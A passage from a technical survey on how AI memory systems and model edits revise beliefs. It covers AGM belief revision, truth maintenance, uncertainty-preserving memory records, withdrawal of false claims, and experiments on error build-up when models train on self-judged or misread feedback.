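The success postulate requires the agent to believe every new claim, so it conflicts with a write gate, which rejects some of them. Freund and Lehmann explain that AGM assumes the agent has a good reason to prefer the new information, a policy they call "obviously not the right one in every situation".

One solution is to decide whether to accept a claim before revising beliefs, so that the postulates apply only to accepted claims. Friedman and Halpern make a similar distinction between observing something and accepting it. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster, then sees a textbook and a lighter novel hit the ground together. She may reasonably want more trials before changing her mind. This solution keeps the postulates intact, but they don't cover how the system decides which claims to accept.

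Non-prioritised revision includes that decision by making the new claim compete with existing beliefs. In credibility-limited revision, a simple version, the agent has a set C of claims it considers credible:

K ∘ φ = K ∗ φ if φ is in C, and K otherwise

The set C serves as the gate. The assistant might revise its beliefs if the personnel department says that Ada doesn't report to Chen, but leave them unchanged if an anonymous commenter says so. This weakens the success condition, which now requires only that the agent either believe the new claim or keep its beliefs as they were. Another common condition is that anything implied by a credible claim is also credible. A gate that accepts "Ada moved to Building B in March" but rejects "Ada moved to Building B" fails this condition.

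Other versions protect a core of beliefs from revision or accept only part of a claim, as a gate does when it stores a correct ambulance number but rejects a false statement about the fee. These theories make a gate's decisions more orderly but not more accurate, so a gate could satisfy every condition and still have a high false-accept rate.

### When the world has changed

AGM revision suits an agent that has discovered a mistake about an unchanging world. In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon proposed separate postulates for update, which applies when the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* gives the example of a database that lists a table in Office 1 and then receives a report that the table is in Office 2. Under update, the database can conclude that someone moved the table and that the earlier entry was true at the time.

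The difference also affects other beliefs. Suppose the assistant knows that exactly one of Ada and Ben works in Building A, but not which, and then learns that Ada works there. If the new claim describes the same moment as the old belief, Ben must work elsewhere. If Ada has just moved in, Ben may work there too, since he may have been the one there before. The new claim contradicts nothing the assistant believed, so vacuity requires it to keep the belief that only one of them works there. Treating the move as a revision would wrongly rule Ben out. Update avoids this mistake by applying the change to each possible earlier situation separately.

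Friedman and Halpern found that update comes very close to AGM revision when dated statements replace undated ones. If Ada moves to another building, "Ada works in Building A" becomes false, but the move doesn't change whether she worked there on 1 March. This gives a formal reason to store dated facts, as the football example suggested.

### A long series of changes

The original postulates put few constraints on repeated revision, yet a continually learning system may revise its beliefs thousands of times. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates for this case. Under one of them, if a later claim contradicts an earlier one, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if the earlier claim had never arrived. When a memory system that follows this postulate corrects a falsehood, it would also restore any true claim it had dropped for conflicting with that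 falsehood.

Freund and Lehmann proved that this postulate is incompatible with AGM. Their proof revises belief sets by a logical contradiction, which makes them all identical. The postulate then requires a further revision by something trivially true to restore each original set, which is impossible because nothing distinguishes them. A system that needs to undo its mistakes must therefore store something besides its current beliefs, such as a ranking or a history.

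Repetition causes another problem because, as Friedman and Halpern point out, hearing a claim again can strengthen it even if the agent already believes it. Suppose the assistant holds the rule about Building A slightly more firmly than Ada's location. If it learns that Ada doesn't report to Chen, it drops her location. But if a second file has already repeated her location, the assistant may drop the rule instead. If that file is just a copy of the first, such as a duplicate web page or the system's own output, it has changed the result without adding evidence. An audit of only the list of beliefs would have shown no change when the copy arrived.

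Making the smallest possible change each time doesn't guarantee progress towards the truth either. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025) shows that this strategy succeeds only from some initial rankings, and that some of its successes are lost when observations can be wrong.

Truth maintenance systems handle dependencies between beliefs more directly. The system Jon Doyle described in 1979 records the reasons for each derived belief. It would record the rule and Ada's location as the justification for "Ada reports to Chen", and that conclusion as the justification for an instruction to send her leave requests to Chen. If the system withdraws her location, it also withdraws the conclusion and the instruction, unless either has another valid justification. It must also detect circular support, so that it withdraws both a schedule and a memory entry that cite each other when the email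 behind them turns out to be wrong. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) applies Doyle's principle to agent memory, where the system first has to recover the dependencies from past interactions.

### Whether editing a model counts as revision

A model's weights contain no such list of reasons. Model editing tries to change a particular fact in the weights, usually by training the model to give a new answer to one prompt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this can count as rational belief revision and describes 12 open problems.

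Some of these problems concern what the right result would be. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it's unclear whether it should conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Edits also usually arrive without a source, so the model has no basis for deciding how much to trust them. Other problems concern the model itself. A language model may imitate many authors with different beliefs, and nothing in its training specifically teaches it to revise its beliefs consistently. However, Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable data during fine-tuning, so they may have some ability of this kind.

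To measure the problem, the team built an artificial world from Wikidata in which they knew how facts depended on one another, such as how where people studied affected their likely occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter model from scratch on 204 million tokens about this world, then compared its edited beliefs with those of a Bayesian model, which revises probabilities given evidence.

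The Bayesian model estimates a person's place of study by counting how often the training text names each option, starting every count at 1. It then calculates the probability of an occupation:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation given school) × P(school)

Suppose an edit changes which school a model thinks a person attended, giving the new school a probability of 95% and the old one 5%. If 60% of the new school's former students are politicians and 10% of the old school's are, the probability that the person is a politician is 57.5%. A rational edit should therefore change the model's belief about the person's likely occupation as well as the school.

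Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test edits with a rank-1 low-rank adapter. The table shows how often the language model gave the answer that the Bayesian model favoured. The last two columns cover only edits that should have changed the dependent answer.

| Fact tested | All edits, before | All edits, after | Dependent answer should change, before | Dependent answer should change, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
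| Edited fact | 96% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact, same subject | 93% | 76% | 97% | 1% |
| Same kind of fact, another subject | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |

The edits changed the targeted fact and barely affected other subjects, but they almost never updated a dependent fact that should have changed too. So even if a write gate accepts only true claims, each accepted claim can leave the model with outdated beliefs that followed from the old claim. The contamination formula doesn't count these beliefs because they never pass through the gate.

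The model's probabilities were also inconsistent before any edits. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the model's average error on this test was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards, so editing didn't cause this failure. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better, and they tested only one editing method. They also cite earlier studies that found inconsistent beliefs after edits to ordinary pretrained models, so the problem isn't confined to their artificial world.

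### Tests of newer models and a memory system

Models can also fail to revise dependent beliefs when their weights stay fixed. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) gave small models a set of premises and a question, changed one premise, and asked the question again. Qwen3-1.7B answered 20 of 30 questions correctly at first but only 14 after the change. It was right every time the new premise supported the conclusion, but never when the change removed the conclusion's support or added a fact that defeated it. Qwen3-4B fell from 13 correct answers out of 20 to 9, and Phi-4-mini from 19 to 17.

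These samples are too small to rank the models, and Dhanda made them choose a label without reasoning first. Stronger models can be more coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models generally followed basic rules of probability within a single conversation. But their answers often broke those rules across separate conversations, and a memory system may consult its model in many of these. Without reasoning, models also failed to update probabilities accurately, and relying on their updates reduced success on later tasks by at least 30% compared with an oracle.

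Park applied AGM to an external memory in Kumiho, a commercial system that stores facts as a graph. Kumiho keeps every version of a record and moves a label to the current one. Park claims that it satisfies belief-base versions of five of the six basic AGM postulates, all except closure. It also passed all 49 scenarios in Park's own test suite.

This is weaker evidence of good revision than the perfect score suggests. Kumiho withdraws a claim only if a record explicitly contains it. Suppose one record contains "Ada works in Building A" and another contains "If Ada works in Building A, she reports to Chen". If the system tries to withdraw "Ada reports to Chen", it finds no record containing that claim and leaves both records in place, so the claim still follows from them. Park chose this limit to avoid calculating every consequence.

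Park also claims that Kumiho meets a postulate called relevance, which allows a contraction to remove a belief only if that belief helps imply the withdrawn claim. But Kumiho withdraws a claim by removing the whole record that contains it. If Ada's location and her preference for email are in the same record, withdrawing the location also removes the preference, although the two are logically unrelated. Park's proof treats sharing a record as a sufficient connection, but the postulate requires a logical one. Storing one belief per record, which Kumiho supports, would avoid the problem.

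A correct set of current beliefs can still produce a wrong answer. After a user's favourite colour changed from blue to black, Kumiho labelled black as current, but a search scored blue higher, at 4.70 against 3.27 for black. Kumiho relied on an instruction telling the agent to prefer the newer record. A test of the stored beliefs alone would not have detected this ranking problem.

### Objections and possible uses

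It's unclear what would count as a learned model's belief set. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may be spread across its memory, retrieved text, summaries and weights. Developers can avoid part of this problem by applying the theory only to a finite belief base in external memory. But that memory can be internally consistent and still contradict the weights of the model that reads it.

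Full consistency also takes too much computation to guarantee in a large memory. Almeida and Casals note that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Just 30 yes-or-no claims have more than a billion possible combinations. A system can check each claim only against others that share its subject or are linked to it by a recorded dependency, though it will miss some conflicts between other claims. This compromise seems reasonable, since an agent also needs time for its actual task.

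Probabilities may suit uncertain claims better than AGM's choice between belief and disbelief. But ordinary Bayesian updating treats whatever the agent has observed as certain, so it has its own version of the success postulate. The solution is to treat the fact that a source made a claim as the observation, rather than the claim itself. The system can be certain that the staff page contains the sentence "Ada doesn't report to Chen" even if that sentence is false, and can then weigh the page's reliability when judging whether it is true.

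*When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) instead gives outside evidence an adjustable weight λ between 0 and 1. For a claim that is either true or false, the rule is

new log-odds = (1 − λ) × old log-odds + λ × log-odds from the evidence

Suppose the model gives a claim a probability of 90%, and a tool's result suggests 20%. With λ = 0.5, the new probability is 60%. With λ = 0, the model ignores the tool's result, and with λ = 1, it accepts the result completely. In the paper's experiments, tools helped the model when its original belief in the correct answer was weak and harmed it when that belief was strong, so a single fixed weight would probably work badly. Probabilities also require estimates of how facts depend on one another. Hase and colleagues had these estimates because they designed the world, but a deployed system usually lacks them.

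AGM is more useful as a specification for tests than as a procedure for learning. After a system accepts that Ada doesn't report to Chen, a developer could check four things in a new session:

- The system gives the new answer, as success requires for accepted claims.
- An equivalent wording of the claim has the same effect.
- The system's answers about Ada's location and the reporting rule can both be true alongside the new claim.
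- Adding an unrelated claim leaves all these answers unchanged.

The developer should also count how many unrelated true claims the system retains after the correction, because a system that lost everything else could pass the first three checks.

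## Storing claims with their source, date and uncertainty

A system that learns Ada doesn't work in Building A can withdraw "Ada reports to Chen" only if it recorded that one claim depended on the other. Many memory systems keep only the conclusion. Suppose Ben tells a company's assistant, "I think Alice became an administrator", and the assistant saves "Alice is an administrator". Alice is actually a viewer, who has fewer permissions. Someone who discovers this can overwrite the entry, but can't tell from it whether Ben was wrong or Alice's role has since changed, or which decisions relied on it. A structured record would hold more:

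| Field | Content | Use once the claim proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I think Alice became an administrator" | Shows that Ben was unsure |
| Speaker | Ben, in a chat | Leads to Ben's other claims |
| Date | Said on 3 March, start of role unknown | Helps to separate a mistake from a later change |
| Evidence | Link to the chat message | Lets someone reread the original |
| Confidence | 60% | Lets the developer test whether such claims are right 60% of the time |
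| Derivation | Links to a staff summary and two access decisions | Identifies what to recheck |

These fields help only if the system fills them in correctly and the model uses them when it reads the record. They don't make the claim more likely to be true.

### How hearsay becomes fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether memory products preserve a speaker's doubts. Kwon gave two of them, Mem0 and LangMem, casual remarks about Alice's promotion to admin, phrased in five different ways, and both saved a firm, dated statement every time. A store that kept each message word for word never did this. Zep, which organises facts by time, didn't turn "probably" into a firm fact, but it recorded rumours as firm facts for 11 of 12 people.

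An outdated memory can cause harm even without an attacker. In one test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the memory system never saw. An agent using the saved fact wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both products updated the entry and the agent granted no requests wrongly.

Kwon put the false claim directly into the agent's input to separate the effect of the claim's wording from the effect of its source. The table shows the share of requests that each model wrongly granted.

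| Claim about Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Is an admin, according to a user | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Is an admin, according to the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Is an admin, recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

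The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test. Doubtful wording made a large difference, but naming a source made little except with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some expressions of doubt still failed, such as "reportedly an admin", which four of the five models treated exactly like the firm statement. GPT-5.4, a stronger model that Kwon tested separately, rarely acted on hearsay, so newer models may be less vulnerable.

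A source label may matter mainly when a model has to choose between claims. This could explain why Kwon's agents were indifferent to sources, while Schuster and colleagues found that models favour government sources over social media users. Kwon's agents had a single claim, but the models in the other study had two conflicting tables to compare.

Kwon also tried several remedies:

- An "unverified" label cut wrong grants from 77% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5-72B.
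- An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong grants. But even when the memory was correct, every model passed every request to a person instead of deciding.
- A second source, a directory that listed Alice as a viewer, led all three models tested to decide every request correctly. It worked even without the instruction to distrust memory.
- An instruction to the memory system to preserve the speaker's doubts cut wrong grants from 45% to 10%. Firm statements from authoritative sources stayed firm.

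The directory was always right, so the test doesn't show how agents would cope if the second source were also wrong. Kwon's scenarios were small and invented, so the percentages don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. The finding that extraction removes expressions of doubt has better support. It held for two products and, in further tests of Mem0, for nearly every wording across four extraction models. Mao and colleagues also found that agents' notes often overstated what the user had said.

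### Keeping several explanations

A system can also store a claim's uncertainty as a number. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which keeps competing explanations of an observation instead of choosing one. If calls to an online service time out, the agent might record both that the service is down and that it is temporarily limiting requests. An agent that stored only "the service is down" might stop calling it and never discover that it was only limiting requests.

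Each explanation has a score p. When a new observation supports the explanation, p rises according to the strength of the evidence, Δ:

new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

Suppose the claim "the service is down" starts with a score of 0.7, and another timeout supports it with a strength of 0.6. The new score is 1 − (0.3 × 0.4), or 0.88. If a later observation supports "the service is limiting requests" instead, the system cuts the score for "down" to 0.25 and archives the old value. It shows the agent both explanations with their scores, which needn't add up to 1.

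On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, BeliefMem scored 42.4 with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 scored 41.0 in its developers' published results and 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, BeliefMem completed 58.7% of tasks, compared with 54.0% for the best rival and 22.4% for an agent without memory. It also corrected planted errors nearly twice as often as a memory that stored single conclusions.

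It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from keeping several explanations. When the researchers replaced them with single conclusions, success in ALFWorld fell to 28.7%. Mem0 also stores single conclusions but reached 39.8%, so the replacement probably removed or damaged something else that mattered.

The update rule also has weaknesses. Every new explanation, even a rumour, starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. A copied report with a strength of 0.7 would raise a score from 0.7 to 0.91 without adding evidence, unless the system recognised the copy. One contradicting observation, even from an unreliable source, can reduce a score from 0.99 to 0.25. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so a developer would have to test them against known answers before using them in a write gate.

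Other systems store a number that measures use or usefulness rather than truth. *ElephantBroker* (2026) raises a fact's confidence score when the agent recalls and uses it, which could raise the score of a frequently used falsehood. *Memory as Belief* (2026) estimates how useful a memory is for the current task, but a false memory can sometimes be useful.

### When the cited passages aren't enough

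A link to the evidence is of limited use if it leads to only part of that evidence. *Memory Is a Derivation* reports an audit of 400 memories written from long conversations, 200 from each of two test sets. For each memory, the audit compared the passages the writing system had cited with a wider selection from the same earlier history.

The cited passages were insufficient to support 187 memories, 42.5% of one set and 51.0% of the other. The wider selection supported about 112 of them. A gate that checked only the citations could therefore reject many good memories because the writer had cited too little.

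Showing a gate more of the history didn't make its store cleaner. Of the 391 memories that the researchers could label, 78 were unsupported or contradicted, which is 20%. The reported rates imply the following results when Gemma-4-31B acted as the gate:

| Gate's method | Supported memories stored | Other memories stored | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the citations | 262 | 52 | 16.6% |
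| Check the wider history | 304 | 60 | 16.5% |
| Check the wider history for every detail and relation | 294 | 46 | 13.5% |

Using the wider history saved 42 good memories but also let in eight more bad ones. Checking every detail and relation helped Gemma but made almost no difference for Llama-3.3-70B. Models supplied most of the labels, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

Many bad memories are hard to catch because each part has some support. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, mentioned her supportive social network. In the stored memory, she was already building the academy with that network's support. Repeated rewriting seems to make such changes more common. After four rounds, 78% of Gemma's memories had changed whether an event was planned, uncertain or real, up from 16% when it first extracted them. The rounds differed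 in other ways, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase, but the increase is still a good reason to keep the original wording beside any summary.

### Withdrawing a claim and what depends on it

Databases often group changes into transactions, which the system either completes or cancels as a whole. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply this idea to agents' memory. Suppose a lookup tool wrongly reports that order 841 qualifies for a refund:

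1. The agent saves the claim as a draft and records what it came from. Other agents normally can't see the draft.
2. The system checks the draft before committing it to shared memory. The writer's confidence must be at least 0.6 unless the source is highly trusted. The claim must also be current, and the system must resolve any conflict with existing entries. No claim it depends on may be awaiting withdrawal.
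3. The system blocks irreversible actions, such as paying the refund, while a draft is still waiting.
4. If the claim later proves wrong, the system follows the recorded links. It withdraws beliefs derived from the claim and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It also logs any refund that it can't reverse.

The last step extends the truth maintenance systems described earlier to summaries and actions. A falsehood can still pass the checks in the second step if the agent is confident or the system trusts the source.

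The researchers compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 invented cases. With four of the five models tested, MemTX completed the most cases, between 81 and 96%. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, it completed 75.6%, slightly below the best alternative's 77.8%. In 24 simulated refund tasks, MemTX was the only system that caused no harm with any model. The closest alternative caused harm in a quarter of the tasks with GPT-5.5. The researchers designed the cases around the failures that MemTX is meant to prevent, so its advantage may be smaller in ordinary use.

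All nine systems failed every case in a harder group where an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. GPT-5.5 didn't declare the text's source, so the system had no link to follow. Li and colleagues regard this as the main unsolved problem.

Withdrawing everything linked to a false claim can also remove too much, because some of it may have other support. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a database of linked facts and summaries from 300 cancer abstracts, 61 of them from papers that were later retracted. For each item, the model listed alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient by itself. An item is kept after a withdrawal if at least one of its sets is still complete. For example, a claim supported independently by Ben's remark and a staff directory is kept if Ben's remark is withdrawn.

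The table shows how many searches had at least one item in their top ten results that the retractions should have removed.

| Clean-up method | Contaminated searches |
|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Delete only facts taken directly from the retracted papers | 28.0% |
| Follow the model's lists of evidence | 0.8% |
| Follow the lists, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% |

The last two methods still returned 99.9% of the results that a perfect clean-up would have returned. Rebuilding the database and comparing versions was a poor way to find what the retractions had changed, because two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

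The model's lists of evidence were less reliable for summaries than these results suggest. In ten further tests that withdrew randomly chosen sources, the lists were wrong for 41% of the affected summaries, and every error was to keep a summary that should have been removed. Asking the model for the evidence behind each sentence made the lists right 88 to 100% of the time in the original tests. But Choudhary judged each item by whether the model would still produce it from the remaining sources. The model might produce it from its training instead, so the test doesn't show that those sources support the item.

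If the system has to infer the links, it should check them before withdrawing anything. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a travel itinerary, but a later conversation about trains doesn't. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) withdraws affected items first, then rebuilds and checks them before making them available again. This stops an agent from using a doubtful item during the repair, but makes some good items temporarily unavailable.

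### Removing a false fact from the weights

Weights contain no comparable record of a claim's source or date. A developer can try to edit a claim stored in the weights or use unlearning, which aims to make the model behave as if it had never trained on certain data. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) describes a common procedure for both, in which developers find the parts of the model that seem to store the claim and change only those.

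Editing a model's weights may not fully remove a falsehood. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists partial removal and damage to unrelated abilities among the concerns, and Hase and colleagues found that edits almost never updated facts that depended on the edited one. SERAC, a method described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), keeps corrections in an external memory and overrides the model when a question matches one. Developers can inspect and remove these corrections, but the falsehood remains in the weights and could reappear when a question doesn't match.

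Separate adapters can provide a rough record of where claims are stored. Suppose a developer trains ten adapters from the same base model on 100 claims each, and logs which claims went into which adapter. If one claim proves false, the developer can discard the adapter trained on it and train a replacement on the other 99 claims, leaving the other nine adapters unchanged. This works only while the adapters stay independent. If each one builds on the last, or trains on text that an earlier version generated, the falsehood may have spread to later adapters, and the developer would have to retrain those too. Smaller batches reduce the retraining needed to remove a claim but leave more adapters to manage.

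Data attribution tries to trace an answer to its sources by estimating how much each training example contributed to it. One approach compares the direction in which an example pushed the weights with the direction that makes the answer more probable. This can suggest which examples to inspect, but only if the developer kept the training data. Wilson and colleagues found that questions in the same batch change one another's answers, which can make the effects of many examples hard to separate. Even after a correct attribution, the developer still has to edit or retrain the model to remove a false claim. Claims that are likely to need correction, such as roles and deadlines, are therefore easier to manage in external memory.

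## Measuring error build-up over long runs

A system that can withdraw false claims will still accumulate them if new ones appear faster than it removes them. A simple model shows what decides the outcome. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment:

false entries tomorrow = false entries today × (1 + b − r) + a

Here a is the number of false entries that arrive from outside each day, and b is the number of new false entries that each existing one produces per day, for example when the system takes in its own summary as a new claim. The share of false entries that the system removes each day is r.

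With a = 2, b = 3% and r = 5%, the number of false entries settles at a/(r − b) = 100. If b is 6% instead, existing errors produce new ones faster than the system removes them, and the number grows without limit. The table starts from a store with no errors.

| Day | False entries, b = 3% | False entries, b = 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 30 |
| 60 | 70 | 163 |
| 365 | 100 | 7,357 |

After two weeks the systems look almost the same, and one holds twice as many false entries as the other only after about 50 days. A better write gate reduces a, which helps a lot when b is below r. When b is above r, halving a delays the growth by only about 70 days in the long run. The developer then has to reduce b, by stopping the system's output from re-entering as evidence, or increase r. Real rates wouldn't stay constant, and a real store can't grow forever, but whether b exceeds r would still matter.

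### What to track and what to compare it with

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Check a random sample of stored entries | Whether the store is getting dirtier |
| Held-out accuracy | Ask questions that never enter training or memory | Whether the system is getting better at its task |
| Retention of old facts | Retest early facts after every later update | Whether new writes damage earlier ones |
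| Spread of a planted error | Run two copies on the same inputs, add one false entry to one copy, and compare | How many new errors one error produces |

Planting an error gives the most direct estimate of b, but the copies also differ randomly, so the developer needs many pairs of copies. None of the long experiments below measured b this way.

*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) lists four criteria for systems that edit facts in a model's weights. The model should give the new answer, apply it when someone rewords the question, leave unrelated answers alone, and keep its general abilities as edits accumulate.

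Retention needs repeated testing because a model can learn each update well and lose it soon afterwards. In the experiment with 100 batches of questions described earlier, Zhang and colleagues retested every old batch after each new one. Models answered almost perfectly just after learning a batch, but with plain sequential training, accuracy on that batch fell below half its initial level after one or two more batches. The best combinations of remedies extended this half-life to between 19 and 44 batches, depending on the dataset, but accuracy kept falling. General ability also declined under every method.

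A long experiment needs several controls. An oracle that selects only correct material shows what the system could learn without selection errors. Comparison with a model that is never updated shows whether learning has done more harm than good, and whether scores are falling only because later tasks are harder. The experiment should be repeated because one early accident can determine a run's outcome. The test questions and the grader should stay fixed, and the questions should be kept out of the training data.

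*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) says that evaluations usually assume memory helps and don't measure the harm it does. Its own test includes an automatic check that the agent can't get the fact it needs from the question or a tool, so the agent has to remember that fact to do well.

### A year of self-judging

Kongsilp's study, dated November 2026, has most of these controls. It covers 127 simulated "lives" of 14 days to a year. In most of them, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, handles shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated online store. The model attempts 30 requests a day, and a judge decides which attempts become lessons. At night, the system trains a low-rank adapter on these lessons and replays recent ones. The study regularly tests the model on the same 50 requests, which it never trains on, and scores it from 0 to 100.

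In the first experiment, five groups of five lives differed in their judge. The model started at about 13.

| Judge | Basis for accepting a lesson | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
| Self | The model's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Self with feedback | The same review, with the user's words | 23 |
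| None | No training | 14 |

By day 7, lives with the self judge averaged 55, close to the oracle's 62. By day 14, all nine surviving self-judged lives, with or without feedback, scored lower than they had on day 7. One other life had crashed early.

Kongsilp then ran five lives with self-judging and user feedback for a year. They peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to their starting level by day 14, and finished at an average of 5, with three of the five at zero. A single life with the oracle stayed between 55 and 64 from day 14 on. Four adapter designs, some intended to protect earlier learning, didn't prevent the decline.

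This is strong evidence that self-judged training can fail after a good start, but weaker evidence that bad judgments alone caused the failure. In lives with any judge other than the oracle, the model could also retry rejected attempts, and it trained on comparisons between failed attempts and successful retries. Kongsilp didn't test an oracle with retries or a self-judge without them.

### Polite reactions mistaken for success

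So that the shopping model wouldn't judge itself, Kongsilp built a separate model that classifies the user's reaction and stays fixed during a life. It sees the request and what the user does and says next, but not what the shopping model did. The first version was tested with users who reacted plainly to the result, and four of its five lives reached 34 to 59 by day 14.

The next experiment used a revised classifier and more realistic users, who might give up politely, reply vaguely or leave without a word. Three of the five lives fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of the three had learned from between one and three failures that the classifier had misclassified as successes. In one case, the user wanted size 6.5 loafers for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the classifier gave the attempt the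 top score with 92% confidence.

The three lives had so few lessons that a single bad one could make up most of a night's training. The bad lessons also all taught the model to end without a purchase, so they couldn't cancel out as unrelated errors can. Across the WebShop experiments, models that collapsed bought something on only 4% of exam tasks, compared with 19% before any training. Once a model has stopped buying, nearly all its attempts fail, and any failures the judge accepts reinforce the habit. This is the kind of feedback that b represents, though Kongsilp didn't estimate such a rate.

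Contamination, the share of failed attempts among the lessons, had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final exam score across the 97 lives of 14 days that learned at least once. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in contamination went with a lower score. The correlation overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed can supply only failures. It also depends on large differences between judges. It was −0.61 without the oracle lives, and weak among the self-judged lives alone.

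The first night is a better test because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 lives that used a reaction classifier, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

### Clean lessons that still faded

The third version of the classifier first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the reaction only if so. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, down from 15.8%. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

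Kongsilp planned this experiment for 14 days but extended it to 60, which revealed a decline that the shorter run would have missed. On day 14, the method appeared to work in most cases, with four of the five lives scoring between 53 and 60, close to the oracle's 63. The fifth had collapsed after learning from one polite give-up. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, while the oracle lives still averaged 62.

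Bad lessons don't easily explain this decline, because only 2 to 10% of the four lives' lessons were failures. But those lives learned only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the oracle. This scarcity may have caused the decline, although lives with even fewer lessons had held their gains for 14 days in an earlier experiment. Kongsilp proposes limiting an oracle to two lessons a day, which would show whether scarcity alone can cause the decline. Until someone does this, a developer can't assume that a very strict gate is safe just because its store contains few bad lessons.

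### Customers who thanked an agent that had failed

In WebShop, the simulated user knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the customer can't see the company's database. The model handled airline and retail requests, and its exams also included telecom requests, which it never practised. Kongsilp ran three lives of 30 days for each combination of judge and model size.

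The classifier generally identified customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed tasks for which the customer had thanked the agent. A customer might not know that the agent had charged the wrong card or broken a company rule. In conversations recorded before any training, the classifier accepted 30% of failed airline tasks and only 6% of successful ones. At those rates, if a quarter of tasks succeed, 94% of the accepted lessons come from failures. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse the customer's request, which may help explain why satisfaction was a poor guide to success.

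With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, success across all exam tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Learning from the oracle also lowered success, from 23% to 13%. The oracle accepted only correct work, but nearly three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often. Airline success rose from 28% to 35%, while retail success fell from 11% to 6% and telecom success fell from 32% to 10%. A gate may therefore need to balance subjects as well as reject errors. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only three lives per condition and no control without training.

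### Decline in text memories

Larger models can show a similar rise and fall when they keep rewriting lessons in an external memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four models full control of such a memory over 400 steps of abstract puzzles. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
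| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring a decline from the highest point of a noisy curve exaggerates it. Memory still improved Claude Sonnet 5's performance, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended with lower scores with memory than without it.

The researchers also ran a test that helps explain how errors in a memory lead to more errors. In this test, GPT-5.4 could add lessons but not rewrite them. It reached 50% accuracy when it could see its earlier lessons while writing new ones, and 70% when it couldn't, so the earlier lessons must have made the later ones worse. Keeping the raw records and writing no lessons gave 76.6%.

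Repeated runs make chance an unlikely explanation for the decline. Over ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4's accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting and 38.5% after ten. The 54% failure rate quoted earlier comes from the paper's abstract and refers to a smaller test of 19 puzzles. The main text gives 54% as the accuracy on that test, so the failure rate was probably about 46%.

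*UMEM* (Ye, Jiang et al., 2026) tries to prevent this decline by training a small model to write more general lessons. During training, each proposed lesson is tested on three similar questions. It earns reward if it corrects wrong answers or shortens right ones, and loses reward if it makes right answers wrong. The model that answers the questions doesn't change. On ALFWorld's household tasks, GPT-5.1 succeeded 61.9% of the time without memory, 77.6% with the best competing memory method and 82.8% with UMEM.

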